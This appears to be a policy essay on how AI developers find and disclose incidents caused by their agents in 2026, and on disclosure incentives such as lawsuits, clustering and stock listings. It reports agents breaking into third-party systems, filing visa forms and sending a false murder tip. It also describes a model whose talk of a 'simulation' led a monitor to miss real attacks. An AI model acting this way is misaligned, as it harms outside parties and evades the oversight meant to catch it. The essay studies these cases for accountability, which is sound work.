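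Companies seem more likely to hide attacks when fewer people are watching. Those that withheld attacks had fewer financial analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary by the same researchers, notes that many companies confirmed a breach only after someone else had revealed it. Target, the American retailer, did so after customers and credit card companies had reported stolen card details.

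### The 2026 incidents by date

The table sets out when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caused incidents in 2026 and when other people heard about them.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Affected party heard | Public heard | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | Hugging Face detected it | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Probably, under the EU code |
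| OpenAI's agents breach an Australian government system | By mid-July | Unclear | 84 days after the breach | By early October | Unclear |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | Possibly, under the EU code |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third-party systems | January | August | By September | September, from Anthropic | Possibly, under the EU code |
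| Anthropic's model files 20 visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October, from Anthropic and the State Department | None |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, from the police and Anthropic | None |
| Google's Gemini breaches another system | May | Unclear | Unclear | About four months later, when Google confirmed it | Unclear |

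PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 August visa forms to 2025, which would make the delay more than a year, but Hoefer's account implies 2026.

One of Meta's models also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

No law clearly required the developer to tell the public in any of these cases, and even the EU code only requires reports to officials. Developers had made few commitments of their own. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found none, though OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans for AI safety incidents.

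In the Hugging Face case, the victim went public first. OpenAI might have come forward anyway, but the case is more like Target's than like a voluntary disclosure.

Anthropic's disclosures are harder to explain as a response to exposure. In July, Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in. A spam filter had caught the false murder tip before any detective saw it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Philadelphia's police would almost certainly not have discovered where the tip came from. Under a simple reading of the model, Anthropic would have stayed silent.

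However, discovery was more likely than the victims' ignorance suggests. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, knew about the July break-ins. By the end of that month, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts, and it later agreed that its employees could share confidential information with METR. Hiding an incident from people with that kind of access would have been risky, and an exposed cover-up would have seriously damaged a company that markets itself on safety.

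### Finding failures took longer than admitting them

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip and nine more to tell the police. It took longer, about three months, to find the earliest of the three break-ins, which dated from April, but it told the first victims three days after finding it.

Despite the delay, the evidence was not hard to find. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Records of the April incident had been available for months. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests as they ran would have revealed the problem sooner.

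In Dye's model, managers either happen to know something or don't, but a developer can choose how much to know. One that never reads its agents' logs can truthfully say it is unaware of any incidents, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that searched carefully and found nothing. Reporting deadlines that start at discovery give developers another reason not to look.

Rare failures are also easier to miss by accident. The three July incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. As a rough illustration, a developer that checked 10,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a one in three chance of including at least one of the six. If such runs became ten times rarer, the chance would fall to about one in 25, and an honest developer would probably publish nothing because it had found nothing.

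A developer that searches for failures can still miss some. In its July review, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and overlooked a set of test runs that also had internet access. It found the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which led it to the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using simple signs of internet access to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found no other case as severe as those four.

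That scan was more thorough than anything a regulator had required, but the reviewer was an AI model from the same company. Anthropic reported that some of its monitoring tools would have missed the worst of the incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

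### Did one disclosure bring others?

Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. By October, four developers had disclosed about 30 cases, so the disclosures seem to have clustered.

Car recalls cluster too. Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together* reports on research into 3,117 American recalls between 1966 and 2013. About 73% came in clusters, which lasted 34 days and contained an average of 7.6 recalls after the first. George Ball, one of the researchers, said that carmakers whose recalls came in clusters saw their share prices fall much less. He left open whether they did this deliberately. Some recalls may have clustered because carmakers bought the same faulty part.

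OpenAI's disclosure could have encouraged other developers to disclose their own failures. It may have made an admission by Anthropic less shocking, which lowers *L* in the model, and led journalists and politicians to suspect that other developers had similar problems, which raises *q*. These two effects are plausible but unmeasured. The dates and Anthropic's own account show that the disclosure also taught engineers what to look for.

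A company that discloses second can also compare its incidents with the first company's in a way that favors itself. In its July post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed ways its own incidents differed. Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and seemed to believe its targets were simulated.

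In September, Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation. The explanation had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and further experiments indicated that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. For example, when researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blamed the earlier mistake partly on its desire to disclose quickly. Officials who want fast reports will have to accept that some will be wrong, and should require corrections.

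Anthropic did the opposite of what the cyberattack study would suggest. According to its October post, quoted by PJ Media, the company first looked for incidents as serious as those in July, then for milder ones. It published the break-ins in July and September, and the visa forms and the murder tip in October. This is evidence that at least one developer was willing to admit its worst known failures before its milder ones. Nobody outside the company can check whether it left anything out, although METR's investigation should help.

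All this happened when agent incidents were often in the news. If incidents become rare, a developer may have no competitor's scandal to prompt it to look for failures, and if it finds one, no competitor's recent admission to make its own less conspicuous. Clustering therefore suggests that disclosures could decline faster than failures.

### What a stock-market listing changes

In late October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and told investors in the filing that four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* adds that in one case the model gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's private information. This shows that a listing can turn a voluntary blog post into a statement with legal consequences.

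Ninety-three of the filing's 335 pages describe risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes finance professor Jay Ritter as saying that companies commonly list many risks when they go public. Long warnings also help a company defend itself if investors sue. The risk section is therefore weak evidence that the company is unusually candid, except where it describes events that have already happened.

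Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that a serious incident at any developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and lead to sweeping regulation. If Anthropic believes this, it has a financial interest in its competitors' safety, and so a reason to watch them, as nuclear operators watch one another. It also has an interest in nobody's failures becoming public, and the two interests conflict over disclosure.

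After a listing, financial analysts will follow the company, and in the cyberattack study, companies with more analysts were more likely to disclose. Shareholders can sue if managers hide something important. But American securities rules require companies to disclose events that are material, meaning important enough to matter to investors. CBS News reports that Anthropic could be worth more than $1 trillion. Twenty incomplete visa forms would not be material to a company of that size, and a break-in that harmed a small business might not be either. Managers would decide which incidents were material, and many of the failures most useful to safety researchers would probably not qualify.

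A listed developer would also see the cost of an admission in its share price within minutes. If a company worth $1 trillion suffered the average falls from the cyberattack study, its market value would drop by $7.2 billion in the month after it disclosed an incident, or by $35.6 billion if an outsider exposed one it had withheld. These sums are only a rough illustration, since the study included no AI developers and investors may react differently to agent failures than to stolen card details. Still, they suggest that a listing could increase both the temptation to withhold an incident and the penalty for being caught.

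Managers who know about an undisclosed incident could also sell shares before it becomes public. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld cyberattacks. Managers were less likely to trade on the information when state law clearly required them to report the attack than when the decision was left to their judgement. This favours clear reporting duties over broad tests like materiality, wherever the threshold is set.

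### Lawsuits and protection for early reporters

Amir and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits is the real reason companies don't disclose cyberattacks, though companies usually say the attack was immaterial. Lawsuits follow almost automatically when a company discloses a breach, and they also follow when an outsider exposes one. A company that stays silent therefore has some chance of avoiding lawsuits altogether, and it faces no extra ones if the breach becomes public anyway.

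The same study also found that companies in high-tech industries, which face more shareholder lawsuits, were more likely to disclose. This seems to point the opposite way, probably because legal risk has two parts. Lawsuits over the failure itself raise *L* and encourage silence, while lawsuits over concealment raise *K* and encourage disclosure. Cruise's incomplete account of its robotaxi collision shows how large *K* can be.

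AI developers could face lawsuits of both kinds, but in 2026 the official reaction to voluntary disclosure was mostly hostile. On 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called Anthropic's answers about its July incidents "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs or said how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. In an August letter, the office had called for hearings and an investigation into Anthropic's culpability.

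The White House task force responded similarly to the visa forms, which Anthropic had also reported itself. The task force warned that it would not tolerate late reports, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report based on Axios. Philadelphia's police called the delay over the murder tip "unacceptable".

Some of this criticism was fair. A developer whose model sends lies to murder detectives ought to notice in less than 72 days, and outsiders need an answer to Casar's question about how often models go outside their limits. Complaints about slow detection may also push developers to monitor their agents better. But the police knew about the delay only because Anthropic told them. A developer that never searched its logs would have received no criticism, and other companies may have noticed this.

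Legal protection for companies that report early could change this calculation, provided that only those companies receive it. Suppose again that incidents are rare and that *L* equals *K*. Without protection, a developer does better by disclosing when the chance of discovery exceeds 49%. Halving *L* for every developer, including those caught concealing an incident, would lower that threshold to 33%. Halving it only for developers that come forward would lower it to 24%. The liability limit that the White House task force proposed in November would work much better if it applied only to developers that come forward.

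A rule that shields developers from lawsuits could leave victims to pay for the damage, such as a company that lost money when an agent broke into its systems. A rule for agents could instead follow the American scheme for pilots, which excludes accidents. It could waive government fines for developers who promptly report near misses and minor incidents, while still letting victims sue over real damage. This would reduce developers' fear of lawsuits less than a full shield would, but near misses rarely lead to lawsuits.

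Whatever protections exist, a developer can't report an incident it never found. Anthropic plans to publish criteria for what it will report and when. It would help if developers also published how many runs they searched and how. Officials could then tell whether a developer that reported no incidents had checked 481 million transcripts or none.
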